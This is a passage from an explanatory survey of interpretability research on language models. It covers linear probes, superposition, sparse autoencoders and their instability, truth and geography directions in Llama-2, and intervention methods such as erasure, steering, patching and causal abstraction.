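Testing on new texts is essential because a linear probe in 4,096 dimensions can usually fit any labelling of 4,000 examples, including a random one. If the probe fails on new texts, the activations may still contain the information in a form that a linear probe can't read. For example, suppose a feature is present when exactly one of two properties holds, and the activations are (1, 0) and (0, 1) when it is present and (0, 0) and (1, 1) when it is absent. The activations determine the feature completely, but no weighted sum with a threshold separates the two groups.

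Features are hard to name precisely. Park and colleagues studied gender as the step from "king" to "queen", while a team at Anthropic studied gender bias in sentences such as one about asking a nurse a question. A result for one may not carry over to the other, and a result from one model may not carry over to another model trained on different data.

The layer also matters. Park and colleagues' theorems hold for the activation just before the softmax, but in most experiments probes and steering work best around the middle of the network. In one study of six features, including refusal, sycophancy and truthfulness, they worked best at layer 15 of 28. Lee and colleagues list this mismatch as an open problem and object to papers that cite the theorems to justify linear methods at intermediate layers.

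## Whether a network has a definite list of features

A list of two features describes the activations of the four toy words just as well as a list of four. If the activations of real networks are just as ambiguous, which features count as part of a network's ontology depends on the researcher listing them.

Early interpretability researchers hoped that each neuron, an individual unit inside a network's perceptrons, would stand for one feature, so that a list of neurons would be a list of features. But many neurons turned out to respond to several unrelated things, perhaps because networks have more features to store than they have neurons.

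### More features than dimensions

A space with d dimensions has room for only d directions at right angles to each other. Elhage and colleagues proposed in 2022 that networks represent more features than they have dimensions through superposition, in which the features' directions overlap slightly. This overlap causes interference, which means that reading one feature also picks up a little of the others.

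Sparsity, meaning that few features are present at any one time, limits the interference between features. In the earlier example of three vectors 120 degrees apart in a plane, a feature is easy to identify when it is the only one present. If the vectors have length 1 and two features are present with a value of 1 each, the readings are 1/2, 1/2 and −1, so the right features can be identified but their strength is wrong. If all three are present with a value of 1, the vectors cancel out and the activation is the same as when none is present. Most text is closer to the case with one feature, since a report of a tennis final, for example, is rarely also about algebraic geometry.

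### How many will fit

Garg and colleagues worked out how many dimensions a network needs to store m features in superposition so that every value can be read to within an error of ε. They assumed that each value lies between −1 and 1 and that at most k features are non-zero in any text.

The number of dimensions a network needs to represent m features, when at most k are active at once, depends on how the features are read. If any method is allowed, the number is on the order of k log(m/k), according to classical results in compressed sensing, the mathematics of reconstructing sparse signals from few measurements. This method searches all the lists of feature values that would produce the activation for the one with the smallest sum of absolute values, which is much more than a neuron can do with a weighted sum. If a linear probe has to read each feature, about k² log m dimensions are enough,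 and at least about (k²/log k) log(m/k) are necessary.

For a million features with 20 active at a time, and ignoring constants, the numbers are

k log(m/k) = 20 · ln(50,000) ≈ 216 and k² log m = 400 · ln(1,000,000) ≈ 5,500.

The formula for the minimum with linear reading gives about 1,400, but the theorem behind it applies here only to error tolerances above 0.2.

To show that k² log m is enough, Garg and colleagues give each feature a random vector with entries of ±1/√d and use the same vector as its probe. The probe for feature i then returns

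zᵢ + Σ zⱼ (aᵢ·aⱼ),

where the sum runs over the other active features. If no two vectors have a dot product larger than ε/k, the interference is smaller than ε. The chance that a given pair breaks this limit shrinks exponentially as d grows, while the number of pairs is only about m²/2. The necessary d therefore grows with the logarithm of m, which means that the number of features can grow exponentially with d.

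The lower bound starts from a table of how strongly each probe responds to each feature. The diagonal entries are close to 1, and all other entries are interference. In d dimensions the table has rank at most d, so all its rows are combinations of d rows. A theorem by Noga Alon implies that a low-rank table with such a diagonal must have a large entry off the diagonal. Garg and colleagues apply this to every set of m/(4k + 1) features, about 12,300 in the example. If d is too small, every such set contains a pair that interferes by more than ε/k. By Turán's theorem, a result about graphs, there are enough of these pairs that some probe responds this strongly to at least 40 other features. At least 20 of those shift its reading in the same direction. A text with only 20 of those features then produces a reading of more than ε for a feature that is absent.

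With a tolerance of 0.25, the construction in the proof needs about 350,000 dimensions, and language models have only thousands. But that many dimensions would keep interference within the tolerance even for the worst possible set of 20 features. In a typical set, the interference has mixed signs and mostly cancels out, so in 5,500 dimensions it would be around √(20/5,500), or 0.06. A network of ordinary size can therefore represent a very long list of features, provided that it can tolerate occasional errors in reading them.

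### How a sparse autoencoder makes a list

Researchers have no existing list of a network's features, so they estimate the features and their directions together. Their main tool is the sparse autoencoder, a small network that they train on another network's activations.

1. Run the original network on a large body of text and save the activation x at one layer for each token.
2. Multiply x by an encoder matrix, add a constant vector, and set negative entries to zero: f = max(0, W_enc x + b_enc). The result f has many more entries than x, and each entry is called a latent. In a common variant, TopK, only the k largest entries survive.
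3. Rebuild the activation from the latents: x̂ = W_dec f + b_dec. Each column of W_dec is the dictionary vector of one latent, usually scaled to length 1.
4. Compute the loss, ‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ fᵢ. The first term measures the error and the second penalises the use of many latents. TopK doesn't need the penalty.
5. Adjust the matrices slightly to lower the loss, and repeat with new activations.

In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) trained sparse autoencoders on activation vectors with 2,304 entries from Google's Gemma-2-2B. Each autoencoder had 73,728 latents and took about 12 hours to train on 500 million tokens with a single graphics processor.

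The result is a dictionary of vectors and, for any activation, a short list of active latents with their strengths. The latents have no names, so a researcher, or more often a language model, reads the texts that activate a latent most strongly and writes an explanation, such as "adverbs of frequency". Another model then uses the explanation to predict which other texts activate the latent, and its success rate is the latent's interpretability score. None of this guarantees that the latents match the original network's features.

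### Same data, different lists

If a network has one correct list of features, sparse autoencoders trained on it from different random weights should find mostly the same features. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained two sparse autoencoders with 32,768 latents each on a perceptron in the small language model Pythia 160M, using the same eight billion tokens in the same order. They paired the latents of the two runs to maximize overall similarity, once by encoder vector and once by dictionary vector. They counted a latent as shared if it had the same partner both times, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in each. Only 42% of latents were shared on Pythia, and 30% on Llama 3 8B, where the autoencoders had 131,000 latents. Across nine runs on Pythia, about 35% of the latents in a run had no match in any of the other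 eight.

Some of the unmatched latents were interpretable. One was active on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its explanation scored 0.865 out of 1. The procedure paired it with a latent in the other run that was active on fragments of longer words. Each run therefore misses interpretable features that another run would include.

These differences are strong evidence against treating a single dictionary as the network's inventory, but weaker evidence that the network has no inventory. Paulo and Belrose attribute them to the loss function, which has many local minima where training can get stuck. Although the network was the same in each comparison, overlap increased when the sparse autoencoders were trained for longer, and it was higher for those with the older penalty than for TopK.

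Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, found that the latents that recur across runs are mainly responsible for reconstructing activations and preserving the model's predictions. The unstable latents contribute little individually and mostly respond to rare surface forms, but they still reflect subspaces that recur. Suppose that several rare features lie in one plane. One run may learn axes at 0 and 90 degrees and another may learn axes at 30 and 120, yet both reconstruct the same activations. In that case only the plane is definite, and a list of single directions would be too detailed.

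### What the sparsity penalty rewards

Changing the size of the dictionary also changes the list of features. In a small dictionary, one latent may respond to all text in base64, a way of writing data as ordinary characters. In a larger one, separate latents may respond to its letters, its digits and its encoded text. This change, called feature splitting, could be harmless, since a detailed list can be compatible with a rough one, but the penalty on active latents can also distort the list.

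In the toy example with four words, the activation for "cats" differs from that for "car" by an animal vector of length 3 and a plural vector of length 6. If the dictionary has one latent for each vector, scaled to length 1, "cats" needs strengths of 3 and 6, and the penalty is 9λ. The two vectors add up to (−2, 5, 4), which has length √45, so adding a latent for "cats" alone reduces the penalty to about 6.7λ. Both dictionaries rebuild the activation perfectly, but training favours the one with a separate latent for "cats", even though the activations come from only two features.

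In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) looked for a canonical list of features, meaning one that is unique, complete and made of parts that don't divide further. They trained eight sparse autoencoders on one layer of GPT-2 Small, with between 768 and 98,304 latents each, and inserted latents from larger autoencoders into smaller ones. A drop in reconstruction error meant that the smaller autoencoder had been missing something, and a rise meant that the latent duplicated what was already there. Both were common, and the drops showed that the smaller autoencoders were incomplete.

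Leask and colleagues then trained a second sparse autoencoder on the dictionary vectors of the first. It split a latent for "Einstein" into "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person", among others, and many other latents in large dictionaries also broke down into intelligible parts. Researchers therefore can't assume that latents are atomic. The network could still have a separate feature for Einstein, since similar things may have overlapping vectors. Leask and colleagues recommend choosing the dictionary size that suits the task, and are unsure whether canonical units exist.

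A related distortion makes the entries unreliable. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues, 2024) describes a latent in Gemma-2-2B that seemed to mean "starts with S". It was active on most such words but not on "short", where a latent for the word "short" was active instead. The "short" latent's dictionary vector had only about a fifth of the main latent's cosine similarity with the "starts with S" direction, but the latent was active about five times as strongly, which made up the difference. Switching off the "short" latent damaged the model's ability to name the word's first letter, but had almost no effect once the researchers had removed the part of its vector that pointed towards "starts with S".

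They call this absorption and reproduced it with artificial activations built from four known features. The sparse autoencoder recovered all four when the features occurred independently. When one occurred only together with another, the more general latent stopped responding wherever the specific one was active, which saves a latent, as in the "cats" example. They found absorption in every sparse autoencoder they tested on language models, including hundreds of published ones.

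In the experiment with "short", the feature "starts with S" was missing from the dictionary's list, but a linear probe still found it in the activation and the model still used it. This counts against dictionaries, though it gives some support to the idea that the network has definite features.

### Good scores for random networks

A high interpretability score does not establish that a latent reflects something the network learned. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained sparse autoencoders on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on versions of those models whose weights had been replaced with random numbers. In many settings the two sets of autoencoders had similar interpretability scores, especially for the larger models. As a control, the researchers fed a trained model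 a new random vector for every token, so that no word had a consistent representation, and scores fell to near chance.

One possible reason is that text is sparse before any network processes it. If an activation is x = Dz, where z is a sparse list of the few properties present in the text, then multiplying by a random matrix W gives Wx = (WD)z. This changes the directions but leaves z the same, so a sparse autoencoder can still find z. Real networks also contain non-linear steps, but in small simulations these preserved or increased the sparsity.

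However, the random networks' latents tended to respond to a single token, such as "trainers" or "papers", at every depth. In trained networks, latents in later layers responded to a wider range of tokens and could still have clear explanations. The scores don't capture this difference, so a dictionary with a high average score may list only the words in the text rather than what the network has learned.

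Korznikov and colleagues randomised the sparse autoencoder instead. They fixed its encoder or its dictionary vectors at random starting values, or limited how far the dictionary vectors could move, and compared the results with normal training. The restricted versions scored 0.87 for interpretability, against 0.90 with normal training, 0.69 against 0.72 for identifying known concepts from a few latents, and 0.73 against 0.72 for targeted edits. But the limit on movement still left the vectors plenty of room to learn a direction. Each had to keep a cosine of at least 0.8 with its starting value, so it could turn by up to 37 degrees, which is a lot in 2,304 dimensions, where two random vectors have a typical cosine of 0.02.

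Their test on artificial activations, where the true features are known, is harder to dismiss. The activations had 100 dimensions and were made from 3,200 features, with about 20 active at a time and some much more common than others. Three of four popular designs recovered only 7 to 9% of the features, almost all of them common ones, and TopK recovered 43%. Yet all four explained about 71% of the variance, a measure of how well they rebuilt the activations. The task was very hard, because with k (about 20) features active out of m (3,200), k log(m/k) is about 101, which puts 100 dimensions near the limit even for non-linear reading. But TopK recovered 99.9% of the features when all were equally common, so the directions were recoverable.

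On Gemma, the normally trained sparse autoencoders explained about 85% of the variance, leaving about 15% that no feature on the list accounts for. Some of this error must consist of features that a larger dictionary would include, as Leask and colleagues' insertions showed. But Chanin and colleagues cite a finding by Joshua Engels and colleagues that some of it does not break down into linear parts. If so, a longer list of directions would never account for all of the variance.

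### The case for atoms

Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) argue in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* that a definite list could still exist. They assume that linear representation, f = Az, holds exactly for some list of M features, with no negative strengths and at most K features active in any text. They also assume that clearly different combinations of at most K features never produce nearly the same activation. Formally, there is a constant γ > 0 such that ‖Av‖ ≥ γ‖v‖ for every v with at most 2K non-zero entries, which includes the difference between any two such combinations.

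Their uniqueness theorem compares A with any other dictionary that meets the same kind of conditions and reproduces every activation exactly. If the texts are varied enough, any other such dictionary needs at least K entries to describe the activations for some texts, and one of the same size as A needs more than K. A dictionary with fewer than M entries needs at least 2K for some texts. A larger dictionary can still have descriptions as short as A's, for example if its extra entries are redundant.

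Someone who sees a tree by a sidewalk every day might coin the word "sidewalktree". This describes the usual scene in one word, but a tree without a sidewalk then takes two, "nosidewalk" and "sidewalktree". The proof links each true feature to the entries in the other dictionary that are needed to rebuild its direction. If every description is shorter than 2K, a theorem by Philip Hall guarantees that each true feature can be matched to a different entry, so the other dictionary has at least as many entries as there are true features.

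"Varied enough" is a strong condition. Every combination of K features must occur, and the strengths must vary freely within each combination. The toy words don't meet it because animals always have strength 3 and plurals always have strength 6, which is why one vector is enough for "cats". If the strengths varied independently, a single vector couldn't rebuild all the plural animals.

Real dictionaries are also too small and only approximate. Peng and colleagues' recovery principle covers these cases. Let pᵢ be the share of texts in which feature i is active, and let T(m) be the sum of these shares for all features beyond the m most common. A dictionary with m entries whose error is within a constant factor of the best possible recovers every feature with

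pᵢ ≥ C · T(m),

where C doesn't depend on m. As the dictionary grows, T(m) shrinks and rarer features join the list, while the common ones stay. The guarantee is modest. If pᵢ falls off as 1/i², then T(m) is roughly proportional to 1/m, and the condition holds for about the √m most common features. Ignoring constants, that is 362 out of 131,072. Simulated dictionaries recovered a much larger share.

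The theory yields three predictions:

1. Many features in a small dictionary should reappear in every larger one.
2. Dictionaries from different training texts should share the features that are common in both.
3. A general feature that disappears through splitting should return once the dictionary is large enough.

Peng and colleagues tested them with dictionaries of between 512 and 131,072 entries and about 90 million texts. Of the directions in dictionaries with 4,096 entries, 72.6% had a match in all five larger dictionaries for one model and 69.4% for the other, again with a cosine of at least 0.7. Common features were more likely to persist than rare ones. Between dictionaries trained on different collections of text, 26 to 59% of the directions matched, although some of the collections overlapped. For principal component analysis, which finds the directions of greatest variation, the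 match rate was at most 15% and mostly close to zero.

The test of the third prediction used word beginnings, places and species, and recovery was best on average in the two largest dictionaries. The table gives one example from Gemini. For each word beginning, it shows the share of words on which the best latent for "starts with a" was active.

| Dictionary entries | ab- | ah- | ap- | as- |
|---|---|---|---|---|
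| 512 | 96% | 100% | 88% | 99% |
| 2,048 | 24% | 100% | 34% | 39% |
| 131,072 | 95% | 100% | 93% | 98% |

In the medium-sized dictionary, latents for "ab", "ap" and "as" had replaced the one for "a", and each included part of the "a" direction. In the largest, "a" and the longer beginnings had separate directions. The dip disappeared when the smaller dictionaries could use more latents at once, which suggests that splitting comes from too strict a limit on active latents, not from the network.

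These results fit the view that the list is definite for common features but depends on the run for rarer ones. They don't contradict Paulo and Belrose's. When Peng and colleagues changed only the random starting weights, 91.8% of directions matched at 512 entries, 87.0% at 4,096 and 54.5% at 32,768. According to the theory, rarer features cause the disagreement, but a critic could equally say that the list is definite only for common features.

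A critic would also question the assumptions. The equation f = Az has no error term, but real dictionaries leave some variance unexplained. The recovery principle assumes that training comes close to the best possible dictionary and that the number of active latents matches the true K, which nobody knows. Raising the number of active latents from 32 to 128 lowered the share of persistent directions at 4,096 entries from 72.6% to 58.7% for one model and from 69.4% to 63.6% for the other. Natural text also doesn't contain every combination of features. For example, no word starts with both S and T.

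Sometimes one feature implies another, as jazz implies music. Peng and colleagues prove a version of the recovery principle for such cases, but it no longer fixes the directions. For any λ ≥ 0,

z_music a_music + z_jazz a_jazz = (z_music + λ z_jazz) a_music + z_jazz (a_jazz − λ a_music).

Both sides describe the same activation, and each feature is active on the same texts on both sides. Only the direction for jazz differs, so there is still a definite answer to which texts are about jazz. For an ontology, that may matter more than the direction.

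The evidence is also limited because Gemini-embedding-2 and llama-embed-nemotron-8b are embedding models, which turn a whole text into one vector for uses such as search. Peng and colleagues name the residual streams of language models as an obvious next test. A randomised network would be a useful control in that test, because the sparsity of the text alone might make common features reappear across dictionaries.

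## From readable to used: probes and interventions

As the toy example with four words showed, a probe can read a feature perfectly even if the later layers never use it. A successful probe is evidence that the information is present, but showing that the network uses it requires a different kind of experiment.

Finding that information is present in a network's activations also shows less than it might seem to. The network computes its activations from the text, so they can't carry more information about anything than the text does, a result known as the data-processing inequality. A powerful enough probe could detect from the raw words alone whether a sentence is about an animal. Probing results are therefore informative mainly when compared with other results, such as those for a different layer, an untrained network or a different set of labels.

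### Checks on a probe

Guillaume Alain and Yoshua Bengio popularised linear probes in 2016. They fitted a separate linear classifier to each layer of image-recognition networks, without changing the networks, and found that the classifiers' errors fell with depth. The deeper layers held information about the image in a form that a linear function could read, though they had no more of it than the pixels did. Alain and Bengio were probing for the labels that the networks had to output anyway, so there was little doubt that the networks used this information. That became less clear when researchers began to probe for properties that nobody had trained the network to report, such as parts of speech.

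A probe with many weights can also learn the task by itself. To detect this, John Hewitt and Percy Liang introduced control tasks in 2019. They give every word a random label, the same one each time it occurs, and train the same kind of probe to predict it. The network can't have learned these labels, so any success comes from the probe memorising them. Selectivity is the accuracy on the real task minus the accuracy on the control task. Suppose one probe scores 97% on parts of speech and 92% on random labels, while a simpler one scores 96% and 70%. The simpler probe is better evidence about the network, because its selectivity is 26 points, compared with 5 for the other probe.

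Comparing a trained network with an untrained one helps catch a different error, crediting training for information that even a random network preserves from its input. A random network still gives "cat" and "car" different activations, and a probe can learn which words are nouns from those differences alone. Heap and colleagues found the same problem with sparse autoencoders.

The wording of the examples can also give the answer away. Pranjal Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, proposes reading every probe score against a floor, the best score attainable from a simple description of the input, and a ceiling, the best score attainable from the full input. The normalised score is

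U = (probe score − floor) / (ceiling − floor).

Garg tested probes that seemed to read a user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status from the activations of Llama-2-Chat. The probes were 94 to 98% accurate, but a classifier that only counted short sequences of text in the conversations reached 92 to 98%. The conversations were role-played and written to reveal these attributes, so we can't tell from the probes' accuracy whether the model represents its users.

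A low score can also mislead. In small transformers that Garg trained on a statistical task, one probe's score fell from 0.64 to 0.40 on a new kind of data. The ceiling also fell, from 0.82 to 0.47, because the new data was less informative. The normalised score barely changed (0.78 and 0.82), so the drop was not evidence of a worse representation.

| Check | What researchers do | Error it catches |
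|---|---|---|
| Control task | Train the same probe on random labels | The probe memorises the answers |
| Untrained network | Fit the probe to a network with random weights | The information survives from the input without any learning |
| Input baseline | Predict the property from the surface of the text | The wording gives the answer away |
| Held-out categories | Test on a country, topic or sentence type missing from the probe's training data | The probe learns each category separately, or learns something that only coincides with the property |

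### Places and dates in Llama-2

Gurnee and Tegmark (2023), in *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, tried to extract a literal map of the world from Meta's Llama-2 models. They ran the names of places, people, works and events through the models, recorded the activation at the last token of each name, and fitted linear probes to predict a location or a date. The table gives the R² for names the probes had not seen, using activations from 60% of the way through the models' layers. R² is the share of the variation in locations or dates that the predictions account for. It is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for always guessing the average.

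| Names | Number | Target | Llama-2-7B | Llama-2-70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Places worldwide | 39,585 | Latitude and longitude | 0.881 | 0.911 |
| Places in the US | 29,997 | Latitude and longitude | 0.799 | 0.864 |
| Places in New York City | 19,838 | Latitude and longitude | 0.219 | 0.359 |
| Historical figures | 37,539 | Year of death | 0.785 | 0.835 |
| Songs, films and books | 31,321 | Release date | 0.788 | 0.885 |
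| *New York Times* headlines | 28,389 | Publication date | 0.564 | 0.746 |

Scores rose through the first half of the layers and then levelled off. Non-linear probes did little better and sometimes did worse. Asking the model for the latitude and longitude made almost no difference, but putting ten random tokens before the name lowered the scores.

A high R² doesn't require a map, as Gurnee and Tegmark themselves pointed out. Suppose the network has only one direction per country, with vectors b₁, b₂ and so on that have length 1 and are at right angles to each other. A probe with the weights

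w = latitude₁ b₁ + latitude₂ b₂ + ...

then returns the latitude of the right country's centre for every place. In that case the network knows which country a place is in, and the geography is all in the probe, which learned it from the labels.

To test this, Gurnee and Tegmark left out one country at a time when fitting the probe. They measured proximity error, the share of names whose predictions land closer to a place's true location than the place's own prediction does. Chance is 0.5. For Llama-2-70B, leaving out a country raised the average error from 0.071 to 0.164. Leaving out a US state raised it from 0.121 to 0.188, and leaving out a New York borough raised it from 0.262 to 0.433, which is not far from chance. The probes tended to place a missing country in the right direction from the centre of the data but at the wrong position. Gurnee and Tegmark call this weak evidence for real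 spatial features, because categories that cross borders could have the same effect. "Mediterranean" and "tropical" are possible examples.

The error in predicting dates barely increased. For historical figures, it rose from 0.115 to 0.119 when a century was missing from the probe's training data, though this is an easier test because most missing centuries have neighbours on both sides. The probes also worked across types of place, such as from cities to natural landmarks, with a moderate increase in error, but they transferred less well between songs, films and books.

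Later work makes the country explanation more plausible. *World Properties without World Models* (Barenholtz, 2026) compared Llama-2 with fixed word vectors, which also contain a good deal of geographic information, and found that Llama-2 was better mostly at sorting places into the right country and people into the right century. Within a country or century, every representation ordered the items poorly. Pranjal Garg predicted locations using only counts of two- to four-letter sequences in the place names, and got an R² of 0.61 for world places and 0.46 for US places. The Llama-2 probes still closed 63 to 77% of the gap between those scores and a perfect R² of 1. But for New York, the letter counts scored 0.33, about as good as the best probe, so the probe scores there don't show whether the model has a map of the city or the probes are just picking up borough names and street numbers in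 the text.

An accurate linear probe also doesn't show that the dates lie along a straight line, because a probe can read a value exactly from points on a curve, as with the activation (z, z²). *Probing for Representation Manifolds in Superposition* (2026) fits curves and surfaces to Llama-2-7B's representations of the same dates and places.

To test whether the model uses what a probe finds, Gurnee and Tegmark looked for single neurons whose weights pointed in nearly the same direction as the probe. One such neuron, in layer 19 of Llama-2-7B, had a correlation of 0.77 with the release dates of songs, films and books. They gave the model a prompt saying that a work by a certain artist "was written in 19" and held the neuron at various values. The predicted decade changed with the neuron's value for a song, a film and a book. They also set other neurons to zero while running the model on Wikipedia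 text. Zeroing one "space neuron" mainly worsened predictions of climate classifications. Zeroing another mainly worsened predictions of "Europe" in phrases about the continent's oldest cities or highest mountains.

These experiments show that the model uses the neurons, but they are weaker evidence that it uses coordinates. A neuron that helps to predict "Europe" could track only the continent. The experiment with decades is better evidence, because the prediction followed a graded quantity. *More than Correlation* (Chen, Gan and colleagues, 2023) reports that intervening on spatial representations in two other models, DeBERTa and GPT-Neo, affected next-word prediction and performance on a task that requires geography.

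### Truth and negation

The truth of a statement is harder to find in a model than the location of a city, because the same words can appear in true and false statements. Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark argued in 2023 that language models represent truth along a linear direction. They used sets of simple statements about topics such as the locations of cities, translations from Spanish and the sizes of numbers. Their main evidence was that a probe trained on one set still worked on another.

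Comparison with the input baseline supports the published probes here. When Pranjal Garg trained a classifier on the words and letters of the statements, it reached 97 to 99% accuracy on the number comparisons, so a probe's success within those sets is weak evidence. But a classifier of the same kind, trained on the number sets and tested on Spanish translations, scored 49%, which is about chance, while the published probes reached 97%. When trained on statements about cities and their negations, the probes reached 96 to 99% on negated translations, and the classifier was again at chance.

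A probe trained without negated statements can do much worse than chance on them. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) trained probes on simple factual statements at every layer. From layer 4 onward, the probes were nearly perfect on such statements, but those from layers 4 to 10 had an AUROC close to 0 on the negated versions. AUROC is the chance that a random true statement scores higher than a random false one, so 0.5 is guessing and 0 means that the probe ranks every false statement above every true one. Probes trained the same way on the middle layers did generalize to negations.

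A model that Lennart Bürger and colleagues proposed in 2024 shows how a probe can be exactly backwards. Let τ be 1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and let p be 1 for an affirmative statement and −1 for a negated one. Apart from an offset for the topic, the activation is

τ t + τp s,

where t is a vector for truth itself and s is a vector whose sign flips under negation. For affirmative statements p is 1, so the average difference between true and false points along t + s, and a probe can use that as its weights. If t and s are at right angles, its reading of a negated statement is

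τ (t − s)·(t + s) = τ (‖t‖² − ‖s‖²).

The probe reverses every answer when s is longer than t, and works when t is longer. This would explain the layer results if s is longer in the early layers and t is longer in the middle ones. It also suggests that the early probes measure how well the words in a statement fit together. "Paris" and "France" go together whether or not the sentence contains "not", so a probe that measures this fit will be right about affirmative statements and wrong about their negations.

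The failure Levinstein and Herrmann reported may therefore depend on which activations they probed. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) similarly suggests that whether a probe works on negated statements depends more on the language model than on the type of probe. Either way, Lee and colleagues' rule that a claim must name its layer and inputs also applies to truth directions, and the inputs should include negations.

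Marks and Tegmark also tested whether models use the direction they had found. By moving activations along it, they got models to treat false statements as true and true statements as false. They also compared probes fitted by standard methods with the difference between the average activation for true statements and the average for false ones. The two were about equally accurate, but the difference of averages had more effect on the model's output.

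### Erasing, steering and patching

Erasure asks what the network can no longer do once a feature is gone. To erase what a probe with weights w reads from an activation h, subtract the part of h that lies along w:

h′ = h − (h·w / w·w) w.

In the toy example, erasing the animal feature, (2, 1, 2), turns the activation for "cat", (3, 3, 0), into (1, 2, −2), which is the activation for "car". It likewise turns "cats" into "cars". If the model still chooses correctly between "is" and "are", it doesn't need the animal feature for that choice.

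The weights (3, 1, 2) classified the four words just as well, but erasing the direction they define leaves some of the animal-vehicle distinction in place and distorts the plural score. "Cat" becomes roughly (0.43, 2.14, −1.71) and "car" becomes (0.79, 1.93, −2.14), which still differ, so a new probe could tell animals from vehicles. The plural score of "cat", which should be 0, rises to 1.7.

One way to test whether a network uses a feature is to erase it and measure the effect. Iterative nullspace projection fits a linear probe, erases its direction, and repeats until no linear probe can read the feature. LEACE, a later method, calculates the smallest change that achieves this. Yanai Elazar and colleagues used erasure in a method they called amnesic probing, and found that how well a probe could read a feature did not predict how much the model's performance dropped without it. But a network's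 non-linear layers may recover information that no linear probe can read, so a lack of effect doesn't prove that the network didn't use the feature.

Steering has the opposite weakness, because a large enough push will change almost any output. Adding (2, 1, 2) to "car" once gives "cat". Adding it five times gives (11, 7, 8), which is not the activation for any word. Training adjusted the later layers only for activations that occur, so their response to this one is weak evidence of how the network normally works. At a minimum, researchers should compare the effect with that of random vectors of the same length.

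In activation patching, researchers run the network on one input, copy an activation, and insert it while the network processes another input, so they don't have to invent a value. Copying the whole activation stays close to what the network normally produces, but it also transfers information unrelated to the feature being studied. Researchers can make the patch more precise by copying only the part in a chosen subspace, though this can create a combination that no input would produce.

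Aleksandar Makelov and colleagues showed that such a patch can succeed for the wrong reason. Suppose an activation has two entries. The first is 1 for true statements and −1 for false ones, but the later layers ignore it. The second is always 0, and the later layers simply output it. The network makes no use of truth at all. Now patch a true statement, (1, 0), into a false one, (−1, 0), along the direction (1, 1). The difference between the two is (2, 0), and the part of it along (1, 1) is (1, 1), so the result is

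(−1, 0) + (1, 1) = (0, 1).

The patch changes the output from 0 to 1 by moving information from an entry the network doesn't use into one that normally never varies. This makes it look as if the network had been getting truth from that direction. Patching either entry alone has no effect, so when both entries are known, patching them separately is a simple way to detect this false positive.

Zhengxuan Wu and colleagues replied that even intuitive and desirable explanations can count as illusions under Makelov's definition, and attributed the cases seen in practice to how the patches were trained and evaluated. Their reply seems a fair defence of patching in general. But the toy case still shows that a changed output isn't enough to establish that a model uses a representation, so researchers also have to check how the patch changed the output.

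A stricter test of an intervention is whether a single edit changes the network's predictions correctly over many steps. In *Low-Rank Dynamics-Effective Latent Carriers for Counterfactual Rollout in Learned World Models*, Liu and Chen (2026) trained a small network to predict the motion of two colliding discs. They edited its 192-entry internal state once, within a four-dimensional subspace, to represent a different velocity for one disc, then let the network run on its own for 12 steps. Its predictions followed the intended new path. Edits to position failed the checks for side effects. Liu and Chen don't conclude that the network stores motion in four dimensions, because the effect of the edit spread quickly to the rest of the state.

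### Any algorithm in any network

Interventions can also test whether a network follows a particular algorithm. *Causal Abstraction* (2023) sets out the theory behind these tests. Its proponents hope it will keep interpretability researchers from telling "just-so" stories. Take the prompt "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", which should continue with "Juana". A simple algorithm first records whether the names follow the pattern ABAB or ABBA, then uses that pattern to pick a name. To test whether a network does the same, researchers look for a part of its activations that corresponds to the recorded pattern. If they swap that part between two prompts, the network's answer should change as the algorithm's would if its recorded pattern were swapped. The share of swaps that produce the predicted answer is called the interchange intervention accuracy.

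The relevant part of the activation doesn't have to be a set of neurons, so researchers train an alignment map that converts the activation into new coordinates, make the swap there and convert the result back. The usual method, distributed alignment search, allows only linear maps, but the definition of causal abstraction doesn't require linearity. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) examines what happens without this restriction.

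1. A network implements an algorithm if some alignment map makes all the swaps come out as the algorithm predicts.
2. The map may be any function, as long as it is reversible.
3. Under five assumptions, there is then a perfect map between any network and any algorithm for the same task.
4. A test that every algorithm passes says nothing about which one the network runs.
5. Restricting the maps, for example to linear ones, makes failure possible again, but it assumes an answer to the question of how networks encode information.

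The third step is a theorem. It assumes that the possible inputs can be listed, as texts can; that no two inputs produce the same activation at any layer; that every output can be reached from some activation at every layer; that the steps of the algorithm fit the order of the layers; and that the network solves the task. Roughly, because each input has its own activation, the map can identify the input and write whatever the algorithm would have computed into the new coordinates. After a swap, the map has to convert the result back into an activation, and it can be built to produce one that makes the network give the algorithm's answer. The map therefore supplies the algorithm's computation itself, much as a probe with country latitudes in its weights supplies the latitudes.

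Perfect maps might exist but be impossible to find, so Sutter and colleagues tried training some on Pythia language models with 31 to 410 million parameters, using the task with the two names. Only the two larger models learned the task. Yet non-linear maps reached 100% interchange intervention accuracy on models of every size when their weights were random, even though such models can't do the task. With linear maps, accuracy on the 410-million-parameter model rose as the model was trained, roughly in step with its performance on the task, and came close to perfect only at the end of training.

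There are some good replies, several of them from Sutter and colleagues. The theorem proves only that a map exists, not that it will work on new cases. When Sutter and colleagues trained and tested on different sets of names, the non-linear map failed, which suggests that it had partly memorised the names. Some of the theorem's assumptions can also fail in real networks. For example, a model with a large vocabulary may have words that no activation can make it output. Earlier work on probes also produced remedies for overly powerful ones, including control tasks, which other researchers have since applied to alignment maps.

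Linear maps followed the model's progress, which makes the linear hypothesis more attractive, and Sutter and colleagues say they lean toward it. But they can't justify this intuition formally, and their linear maps sometimes scored higher than the model itself, so even these maps may have learned part of the task. Linearity also doesn't fully protect against misleading results, since the patch in Makelov's example was linear.

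A claim about a network's ontology therefore depends heavily on which maps are permitted. Saying that a network tracks the pattern of names means little if any reversible map is allowed. But if a linear map fitted on some names works on others and fails on an untrained copy of the network, that is evidence, because the result could easily have been different. Li and colleagues' definition of a world model has the same safeguard.

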